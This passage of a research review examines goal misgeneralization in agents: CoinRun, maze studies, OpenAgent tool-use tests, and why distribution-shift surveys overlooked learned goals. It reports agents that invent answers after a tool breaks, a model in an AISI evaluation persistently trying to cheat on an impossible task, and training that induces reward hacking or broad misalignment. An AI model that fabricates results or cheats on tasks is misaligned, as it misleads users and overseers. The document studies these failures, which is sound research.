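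One alternative is to make the agent's decision rule readable. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents a case study in which the policy is a decision tree, a series of simple tests that a person can follow. In training, the agent's target was always in the top right corner of a small grid and the lava never moved. A reader can check whether the tree uses the target's position or just sends the agent to the corner. Large neural networks can't be read this directly, so developers of most agents still rely heavily on behavioural tests.

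### Predicting what an agent will pursue

In their maze study, Brown and Young more directly tested which of two objects an agent would reach first, if it reached either within 200 steps, rather than whether the maze was unfamiliar. Each agent played 100 mazes with each pair of objects. They trained 298 agents in total, 108 in the main analysis and 190 others with a distracting object present.

They then tried to predict these choices from an agent's training history alone. In their model, each colour and shape has a value, and an object's value v is the sum of the values of its features. The predicted chance of reaching object a when object b is also present is

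P(a) = exp(v_a) / [1 + exp(v_a) + exp(v_b)],

where the 1 stands for reaching neither. Training on an object raises its value towards a fixed level, and some features take a larger share of the increase than others. A second stage of training starts from the values that the first stage left behind. The same 57 fitted numbers describe how all 298 agents learn.

For example, suppose an agent trained only on red crosses is put in a new maze with a black cross and a red ring. Calculating from the model's published numbers gives about a 62% chance that the agent reaches the black cross, 8% for the red ring and 30% for neither. According to the model's learned parameters, these networks respond much more strongly to the cross shape than to the colour red.

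The predictions were good but far from perfect. Brown and Young measured the mismatch between predicted and actual choices, with 0 for a perfect match. Assigning equal chances to all three outcomes gave 0.368, while the model gave 0.153 on training histories left out of the fitting. Predicting from only the last stage of training gave 0.207, so earlier training matters. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents trained in one stage, it still made useful predictions for agents trained in two, with a mismatch of 0.185 against 0.378 for equal chances.

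When one object was clearly more popular than the other, the model picked the right one 87.7% of the time. The figure fell to 79.0% when Brown and Young excluded runs in which the agent reached neither object and recalculated the choices. Both figures come from data used to fit the model, but the mismatch was almost the same on held-out histories, so the figures probably aren't inflated by much.

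This is encouraging for anticipating a wrong goal before deployment. But Brown and Young used one type of network and one training method, and trained each agent only once. They also knew which features to include. A model like theirs, with values only for colours and shapes, could not have predicted that the CoinRun agent would run right, because "right" is a direction, not a feature of an object.

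### What a shift test for goals needs

These studies suggest that a test that can reveal a wrong goal needs, above all, situations in which the likely goals lead to different behaviour, as they do when the coin moves. The test's designers therefore have to think of the alternative goals first, or vary the environment widely enough to separate goals they didn't think of.

The intended and wrong goals also have to lead to sufficiently different behavior. Abdel Sadek and colleagues added training mazes in which the cheese was away from the corner but still within a small square around it. They then tested the agents on mazes with cheese anywhere. Ordinary training on this mixture gave low scores for every size of square they tried, while methods that search for mazes that expose the wrong goal sometimes prevented it. A test that moves the cheese only slightly can also miss the wrong goal, because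 an agent heading for the corner may run into the cheese anyway.

The test also needs separate scores for competence and goal, because we can't distinguish lost skill from a wrong goal with a single score. Suppose one maze agent reaches a red ring in 60% of runs and a black cross in 30%, while another reaches the ring in 6% and the cross in 3%. When they reach an object, both choose the ring two thirds of the time, but the first agent reaches an object in 90% of runs and the second in only 9%.

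Even "neither" is ambiguous, because the second agent may be unable to find its way or may not be pursuing either object. Testing it in the same mazes with the object it trained on would help show which. If it reaches that object nearly every time, it can find its way and probably isn't pursuing the others.

Finally, developers need a record of what the agent did instead. Trinh and colleagues could see from average scores that the confidence detectors did worse than random requests, but they learned why only by examining individual runs, where most of the requests came at the far wall. Such a record can also reveal a goal that nobody had listed.

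### Tool-using agents in changed conditions

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) built OpenAgent to test how well language-model agents use software tools, such as a search function or a calculator, when conditions differ from training. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to look up places and do simple calculations in a simulated environment. One version learned by imitating worked examples, and another learned by reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers in the right format.

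They varied four things at test time:

- **Requests:** the user might write vaguely or bury the question in irrelevant detail.
- **Tools:** a tool might have a new name, or keep its name while its description now forbade using it. A tool that had multiplied by 0.5 might now multiply by 0.1.
- **Observations:** a tool might return an error, nothing at all, or an instruction to use another tool.
- **Subject:** the whole task might move from looking up addresses to booking medical appointments, with the same underlying steps.

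Both versions got worse, though the one trained by reinforcement learning usually performed better. Both did very badly when the steps were reversed and the agent had to call tool B before tool A. They often kept using the old order even though the instructions gave the new one.

When a necessary tool had broken and the agent had no alternative, the right response was to say that the task was impossible, but both versions of the agent usually gave an answer anyway. Lv and colleagues read individual runs and found that the agent trained by imitation treated the error message as a normal result. The agent trained by reinforcement learning often acknowledged that the tool was unavailable and then invented an answer.

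The refusal rate is the same for an agent that misses the problem and one that recognizes it and carries on, so the benchmark's scores don't distinguish them. The second pattern looks a lot like goal misgeneralization. If every task in training has an answer, "give an answer" and "give an answer only if the evidence supports one" lead to the same behaviour in training, but to different behaviour when a tool breaks. Lv and colleagues describe a bias towards completing the task, which they attribute to rewards designed as if every problem were solvable. But the agent might just have a habit of ending with an answer, and the test has no further situations that would distinguish a habit from a goal.

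Additional training examples fixed much of this, but each kind mostly fixed the problem it targeted. The table shows results for the version trained by imitation. The first three columns give the change in accuracy from normal conditions, in percentage points, and the last gives the share of impossible tasks the model refused.

| Examples added to training | Familiar tool now forbidden | Told to use another tool | Order of steps reversed | Refuses after fatal error |
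|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| Unexpected feedback | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7% |
| Impossible tasks | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2% |
| Renamed tools | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1% |
| All three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |

Training on examples of impossible tasks raised the share of such tasks the agent refused from almost none to nearly all, but its accuracy under the other changes stayed poor. Competence and the tendency to refuse are therefore at least partly separate in this agent, and one overall score would obscure that. Before any of this training, the model had refused 12.2% of the impossible tasks, so learning from successful examples had made it less likely to refuse.

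Developers can also directly train an agent to ask for help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) scores agents on whether they ask when they need to and avoid asking when they don't. Reinforcement learning based on this score improved both on new tasks. Training only on database queries also improved asking in software engineering, and training only on software engineering improved asking in database queries. These results are better than the CoinRun detectors', perhaps because the agent learned during training when to ask, whereas Trinh and colleagues added a detector to a finished agent. But the training rewards an agent for recognizing that it lacks information, and an agent confidently pursuing the wrong goal may not seem to lack any.

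A simple instruction can also make language-model agents more cautious. Plaut describes an experiment in which Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks. They told the agents to quit if they couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. Average safety rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by 0.03. The experiment doesn't show whether the agents became safer because they were told to quit or whether any reminder about safety would have worked. It also didn't test what the agents were trying to achieve.

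### Wrong goals in language models

Plaut knew of no systematic study of goal misgeneralization in language models. Shah and colleagues' example of Gopher generating the question "What's 6?" is real, but it is a single small case. A systematic study would first need to establish what counts as a new situation. This is hard because developers usually don't publish the text on which they first train a model, and a situation that never came up in its later training as an assistant may have appeared many times in that text.

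Several experiments from 2025 and 2026, cited by Brown and Young, also show that training on one task can change a language model's behaviour elsewhere. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues found that training on a narrow task can make a model behave badly across a broad range of situations. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor and colleagues found a similar effect after training models to cheat on harmless tasks. These results matter for shift testing because the bad behaviour appears far from the training task. But the training usually contained bad examples, so these experiments are not cases of a wrong goal learned from correct feedback.

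AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a related problem from a real evaluation, in which a model persistently tried to cheat on a task that a setup error had made impossible. Like the agent with the broken tool, it kept going when it should have stopped. But this doesn't show that the model had learned a wrong goal from correct feedback, since its earlier training may have rewarded cheating.

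If a model can tell a test from real use, the test is itself a shifted setting, because the model may behave differently in situations it takes to be real. For the same reason, Plaut treats the change from supervised to unsupervised operation as a distribution shift.

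## Did research on distribution shift ask about goals, and if not, why not?

Researchers working on distribution shift rarely asked what goal a system had learned. Langosco and colleagues wrote in their 2022 CoinRun paper that no earlier academic work had focused on goal misgeneralization, and surveys of shift research mostly support this claim. The reason is less clear. Most shift benchmarks did not involve agents, and for years most agents lost too much skill in new settings to reveal a wrong goal. But by 2021 some researchers were studying fairly capable agents in new settings, and they rarely asked about goals either.

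### What the surveys cover

Authors benefit from calling their result new, so the statement needs checking. Survey articles are a good place to look, because each reviews a large literature and usually ends with a list of open problems.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) open *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* by saying that a trustworthy image-recognition system should reject unknown inputs or hand them to a person. In the version updated in July 2022, they support that sentence with eight citations, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* roadmap and Hendrycks and Mazeika's *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a guide to analysing existential risk from AI. In their challenges, future directions and conclusion, they ask for larger benchmarks, more theory, and detectors for other tasks such as locating objects and predicting time series,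 but they don't mention agents' goals.

The classification of shifts as covariate or semantic has no obvious place for a wrong goal. After a covariate shift, a good model should keep answering correctly. In a semantic shift, new classes appear, and the model should decline to answer. Moving the coin in CoinRun adds no new kind of object, so it looks like a covariate shift, which a good system should handle. The CoinRun agent still gets through the level very well, but it does not pursue the coin, which is the purpose of the game.

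Although Hendrycks has a strong interest in catastrophic risk, a survey he co-wrote, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, keeps to reliability. Its sections on open challenges discuss fairness, explainability and resistance to attackers, but not goals. They do describe a classifier that relies on a proxy. It has learned to associate water with waterbirds, so it may confidently label a boat "waterbird". The survey treats this as a problem of bias that also makes detection harder.

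Two surveys from 2025 also focus on correct labelling. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines domain generalization as learning to do well on unseen domains "that share the same label space", so success means giving the right labels. In *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation*, Schwonberg and Gottschalk (2025) review methods for labelling every pixel of an image in unfamiliar settings. They name biomedicine and automated driving as uses in their abstract, and report there that large pretrained models have strongly influenced performance.

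*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) is the most informative case. It reviews research on agents that enter new environments without further training, and its benchmarks include Procgen, the set of program-generated games from which Langosco's group later took CoinRun. Its recommendations for future work run to several pages, but none concerns an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal.

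They came close to asking about goals twice. They call variation in the reward function "very under-studied", but they mean that an agent should be able to carry out a new task it is given. In CoinRun, the task never changes. A benchmark with new tasks might still have exposed a misgeneralized goal, if an agent had ignored its new instructions and kept pursuing the old goal.

Kirk and colleagues also discuss learning a reward function from human demonstrations, which is often easier than writing one. They point out that the learned function has to generalize to new environments. A function that fits the demonstrations but generalizes badly would train an agent towards something its designers never wanted. They treat this as a separate problem from the one they survey, which is whether the agent's behaviour generalizes.

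Surveys show what their authors considered important. Some of the papers they cite may have discussed goals in passing. The two from 2025 are about labelling data, where one would least expect a discussion of goals.

### Where safety researchers filed the question

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed AI safety research of all kinds, most of it peer-reviewed. They screened 2,783 papers, kept 383 and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group concerns noise and outliers. They chose two papers to represent it, based on number of citations, and these were the 2016 softmax baseline for detecting unfamiliar inputs and ImageNet-C.

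Conflicts between agents' goals and human preferences belong to a different group, "lack of control enforcement", the fourth largest. Its representative papers cover training language models with human feedback and learning from demonstrations. Safety researchers therefore did study goals, but mostly separately from their research on unfamiliar data.

The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", includes theoretical papers on agents that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction. The second smallest covers distributions that change over time. The size of this second group is probably a poor measure of how much shift research exists, because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded papers without a clear safety motive and papers useful only for one application. Those criteria would exclude much of the work on hospitals or satellite images.

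They also compare parts of the field with older kinds of engineering. They think research on classifiers, which emphasizes robustness, generalization and accuracy, reflects the core concerns of reliability engineering. Research on safe agents, they say, resembles control theory because it deals largely with stability and with keeping an agent within set limits. In both comparisons, the system's purpose is taken as given and the question is how well it performs.

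*AI safety* (2020), an earlier study of publication counts, searched separately for 13 topics. The search for distributional shift required the word "generalization" or "safety", and the search for value alignment required "ethics". It had no search for goals that go wrong because of a shift.

Neither study measures how often shift papers mention goals. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh ran their search on 1 November 2023, little more than a year after the CoinRun paper appeared. They left out most preprints and all discussion on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where alignment researchers exchange ideas. A proper count would require sampling shift papers and recording which ones discuss what a system is trying to do. The evidence so far supports the claim that the main surveys rarely mention goals, but it is not enough to give a percentage.

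### Researchers who worked on both

David Krueger worked on out-of-distribution generalization before becoming the last-listed author of the CoinRun paper. He had also co-written *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which points out that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* does not directly discuss existential risk, so he was already concerned about extreme risks when the CoinRun experiments appeared. The dates suggest that this concern led him to study misgeneralized goals, but his own account would be stronger evidence.

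The ideas for these experiments came largely from people thinking about alignment. Langosco and colleagues credit the maze with the cheese in the corner to Hubinger, and the game of keys and chests to a 2019 proposal by Barnett. To run the experiments, they modified games from Procgen, which other researchers had built to study ordinary generalization.

They also name an academic forerunner, Singh and colleagues, who observed in 2010 that an agent with limited experience or computing power often earns more of the true reward if it trains on a proxy. This helps explain why agents learn proxies.

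Hendrycks is the clearest exception on the benchmark side. The roadmap he led had already described "competent errors", such as an assistant skilfully booking a flight to the wrong city. In the 2022 guide, Hendrycks and Mazeika count "emergent goals" among the hazards that monitoring should identify. They suggest anomaly detection can help reveal when a system is exploiting a badly chosen proxy.

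They make this case partly in the language of reliability engineering. An event with success probability p has

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

Reliability can be counted in "nines", so a success probability p of 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. If catastrophes happened at random at a constant rate, each extra nine would make one ten times less likely and make civilization last ten times longer on average. Some researchers argue that existential risks therefore justify adding nines without any natural stopping point, so the reliability framing doesn't rule out concern about catastrophe. But this measure only helps if p counts the right things as successes. An agent that runs past the coin to the wall in every level would score as highly reliable if reaching the wall counted as success.

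More researchers have worked on both subjects since 2022. Trinh and colleagues tested standard detectors on CoinRun. Brown and Young cite the survey of agents' generalization and the CoinRun paper together in their opening sentence, and describe goal misgeneralization as one case of the broader question of how an agent's training determines what it will pursue elsewhere.

Krueger and Hendrycks both seem to have worried about catastrophic risk before they wrote about wrong goals. This fits the idea that the question of goals reached research on distribution shift mainly from outside the field, although two people are weak evidence.

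### Missing agents and merged scores

This material contains little direct evidence about motives. Hendrycks explained why he and his co-authors left existential risk implicit in the roadmap. For the other explanations, motives have to be inferred from definitions, dates and stated aims.

The simplest explanation is that a system that only labels pictures has nothing one would naturally call a goal. WILDS excluded most robotics for the related reason that robotics tasks are hard to express as classification. This explanation fits the surveys of classifiers well. But it also implies that people who studied agents would have asked about goals, and the 2021 survey of agents didn't.

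Habits borrowed from research on classifiers may partly explain why research on distribution shift paid little attention to goals. Kirk and colleagues report that supervised learning, which trains systems on labelled examples, inspired many methods for making agents generalize, especially to visual changes. They urge researchers to look beyond it. Researchers who adopted these methods may also have adopted the idea that a failure is simply a drop in performance.

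Scoring gives a reason why a wrong goal could go unnoticed even in an agent. Kirk and colleagues say that researchers usually report generalization as a single number. One common measure in supervised learning is the generalization gap,

gap = average loss on test data − average loss on training data.

For a game, researchers can instead subtract the test score from the training score, but the difference, like an average score, doesn't distinguish lost skill from a wrong goal.

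Researchers studying distribution shift recommended a separate score for each kind of change. Suppose an agent scores 9 with new backgrounds, 9 with new enemies and 2 with the coin moved. A researcher who saw those scores would look closely at the coin, although they wouldn't prove that the agent had learned the wrong goal. Shift researchers were therefore already considering a partial remedy, for reasons unrelated to goals.

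Separate scores would not have been enough, because someone still had to move the coin. In the standard Procgen test, an agent trains on 200 levels of a game and then plays levels from the game's full range. The same program generates both, so the agent meets new layouts, but nobody has deliberately changed what marks success. Kirk and colleagues made the related criticism that purely program-generated tests limit precise experiments, and recommended environments in which researchers can also control particular features. In the CoinRun experiment, researchers controlled the position of the coin.

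Capability and goals are harder to separate in classifiers than in agents. Langosco and colleagues point to adversarial examples, where researchers disagree about whether a fooled network has made a plain mistake or has picked up a real pattern that people don't use. With an agent, one can roughly treat capability as understanding how the environment works and the goal as understanding what earns reward, but there is no such division for a classifier. This is a reason to expect shift researchers to treat failures of capability and failures of goals as one problem, though Langosco and colleagues were explaining why they chose to study agents.

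### Cautious advocates and practical users

Hendrycks's decision to keep existential risk implicit is well documented, but the roadmap discussed wrong goals openly, so a reader could have started work on them without hearing about human extinction. The decision therefore explains less than it may seem to about how much attention researchers gave to goals.

If this strategy of using implicit language had kept goals out of shift research, papers should have discussed them more once advocates spoke openly. Hendrycks and Mazeika did so in 2022, and Yang and colleagues cited them that July without discussing goals. This is weak evidence because only weeks had passed. The surveys from 2025 are slightly better evidence, and they still describe the problem in terms of labels and performance. Implicit language probably does help explain a different omission, which is that shift papers rarely mention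 catastrophe.

Users' needs are a simpler explanation, and the surveys state them openly. Yang and colleagues want a driving system to warn the driver when it detects something that was absent from its training data. A hospital that uses a program to find tumours has good reason to count the tumours it misses, and gains little from asking what the program is "trying" to do.

Driving fits this explanation less neatly, because a self-driving car does choose actions. But in research on image segmentation, the network only labels pixels as road, pedestrian and so on, and another part of the car decides how to steer, so evaluating the network does not test how the car chooses actions. Kirk and colleagues also had practical uses in mind, including autonomous vehicles and robots, and they list poorly specified rewards among the difficulties of using reinforcement learning in the real world. People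 who used agents thus recognised a problem with goals, but it concerned the rewards designers specify rather than the goals agents learn.

### Rewards for measurable progress

Researchers who depend on publications may prefer problems where they can show improvement, and the distribution-shift leaderboards didn't score goals. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe the same mechanism more favourably, saying that good benchmarks make a research aim concrete and draw large communities to it. They also count a field's incentives among the indirect causes of accidents, including whether researchers benefit from safety work that doesn't make systems more capable.

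If this explanation is right, work on wrong goals should have grown once somebody supplied a test. It did to some extent, since Trinh and colleagues used the CoinRun levels and Abdel Sadek and colleagues used mazes with cheese in the corner. But they could also build on a newly named problem and a striking example, so it's hard to credit the test alone.

Some evidence also counts against a simple explanation based on leaderboards. The main finding of a large study by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz was that special methods barely beat ordinary training. The CoinRun paper, whose central result was a failure rather than a better score, appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. Reviewers were therefore willing to accept some work of this kind. But we can't tell from published papers what reviewers rejected or what students decided not to attempt,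 so peer-review records and interviews would be much better evidence.

### Agents too weak to show a wrong goal

Researchers can't see that an agent has the wrong goal unless it keeps its skill in a new environment. According to Kirk and colleagues, much research on reinforcement learning tested agents in the same environment where they had trained. Agents often failed when researchers changed that environment slightly or just gave it a new random starting point.

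Langosco and colleagues list varied training as a precondition for goal misgeneralization. An agent that has only memorized its moves gets stuck in a new level, so researchers can't see where it would have gone.

Procgen, which researchers designed to produce agents with robust skills, dates from 2019, and the first CoinRun results appeared in 2021. The weakness of earlier agents is therefore a good explanation for why research before Procgen didn't address goals. It doesn't explain well why the 2021 survey left goals out, because its authors knew Procgen well.

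Researchers also did not need very powerful systems to study this question. In 2026, Brown and Young still used small networks in mazes eight squares wide, with a training method from 2017. They chose a toy setting so that they could vary the training systematically. They were prompted by a much more recent practice, in which developers train the most advanced AI systems in several stages and intend some of those stages to shape the system's values. Stronger systems seem to have made the question more urgent.

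### Rejected arguments and unread ones

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that the least concerned participants were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. This counts against the possibility that shift researchers knew the arguments about wrong goals and found them unconvincing. If that were so, we would expect the least worried researchers to know those arguments about as well as anyone.

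Only 21% of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that advanced systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as self-preservation. Yet 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 57% (78 minus 21) agreed without having heard of instrumental convergence.

This is indirect evidence against informed rejection. The survey asked about instrumental convergence, not goal misgeneralization, and its participants were AI experts in general, not specifically researchers on distribution shift. It also came years after most of the benchmarks. Scepticism could have caused the unfamiliarity, since people who find a subject implausible may never read about it. Someone can also doubt that machines will have dangerous goals without knowing the technical terms for the idea.

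A lack of contact between shift researchers and alignment researchers is at least as plausible an explanation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that the boundaries of a discipline affect what researchers are expected to read, whom they work with and which trends they take seriously. Early discussion of learned goals took place largely among alignment researchers, outside the journals and conferences that shift researchers followed. However, Yang and colleagues cited three major documents on AI safety in their first sentence, so at least some shift researchers knew of the wider subject. The citations don't show how closely they had read those documents or whether they disagreed with them.

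### One remedy for two problems

More varied training helps with both lost skill and wrong goals, so researchers may have seen no need to tell them apart. The CoinRun results give some evidence that it helps with wrong goals, since placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels made the agent miss it much less often.

But the kind of variety matters. The CoinRun agent's training levels already varied in layout and enemies, but Langosco and colleagues stress that the coin's position needed to vary too. A developer would vary it on purpose only if they suspected that the agent could learn to pursue that position as its goal.

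The timing also counts against this explanation. Researchers identified the problem before they learned that a few scattered coins help, so that finding can't explain why earlier work didn't discuss it. A general faith in varied data could have kept researchers from raising the problem. But Kirk and colleagues describe methods that vary or generate training environments as ways to improve performance, and nothing in their survey suggests they thought these methods had dealt with wrong goals.

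### In defence of the measurable problem

Researchers studying distribution shift had good reasons to work on what they could measure. Models that miss tumours or pedestrians harm people now, and a score lets researchers discover that a promising method doesn't work. Without DomainBed and WILDS, many developers might still believe that special training methods reliably beat ordinary training. In 2016, researchers studying wrong goals had no comparable way to find out whether they were mistaken.

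Research on distribution shift also made the later experiments possible. Until researchers had built agents that kept their skill in new levels, a wrong goal was mostly a thought experiment. The CoinRun team needed Procgen, and Trinh and colleagues needed existing detectors to show that those detectors missed the coin.

Not every safety paper has to deal with the worst case. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that safety depends on many indirect factors, such as cheaper safeguards and better monitoring, and that requiring every project to trace a direct path to a particular failure would be a mistake. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want people to judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits, whether the harm is a biased decision or a catastrophe. By either standard, a better detector of unfamiliar scans is worthwhile even if it reveals nothing about goals.

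Dividing the work this way can mean that a problem involving both groups' subjects gets too little attention. Goal misgeneralization is about goals in new settings, but alignment researchers studied goals and shift researchers studied new settings. For several years, mainly people who happened to follow both fields studied it.

The defence is also stronger for some researchers than for others. Someone who tests a tumour classifier still has no good way to separate its skill from its "goal", and may not need one. Researchers who study agents in simple games have been able to separate the two since the CoinRun experiments.
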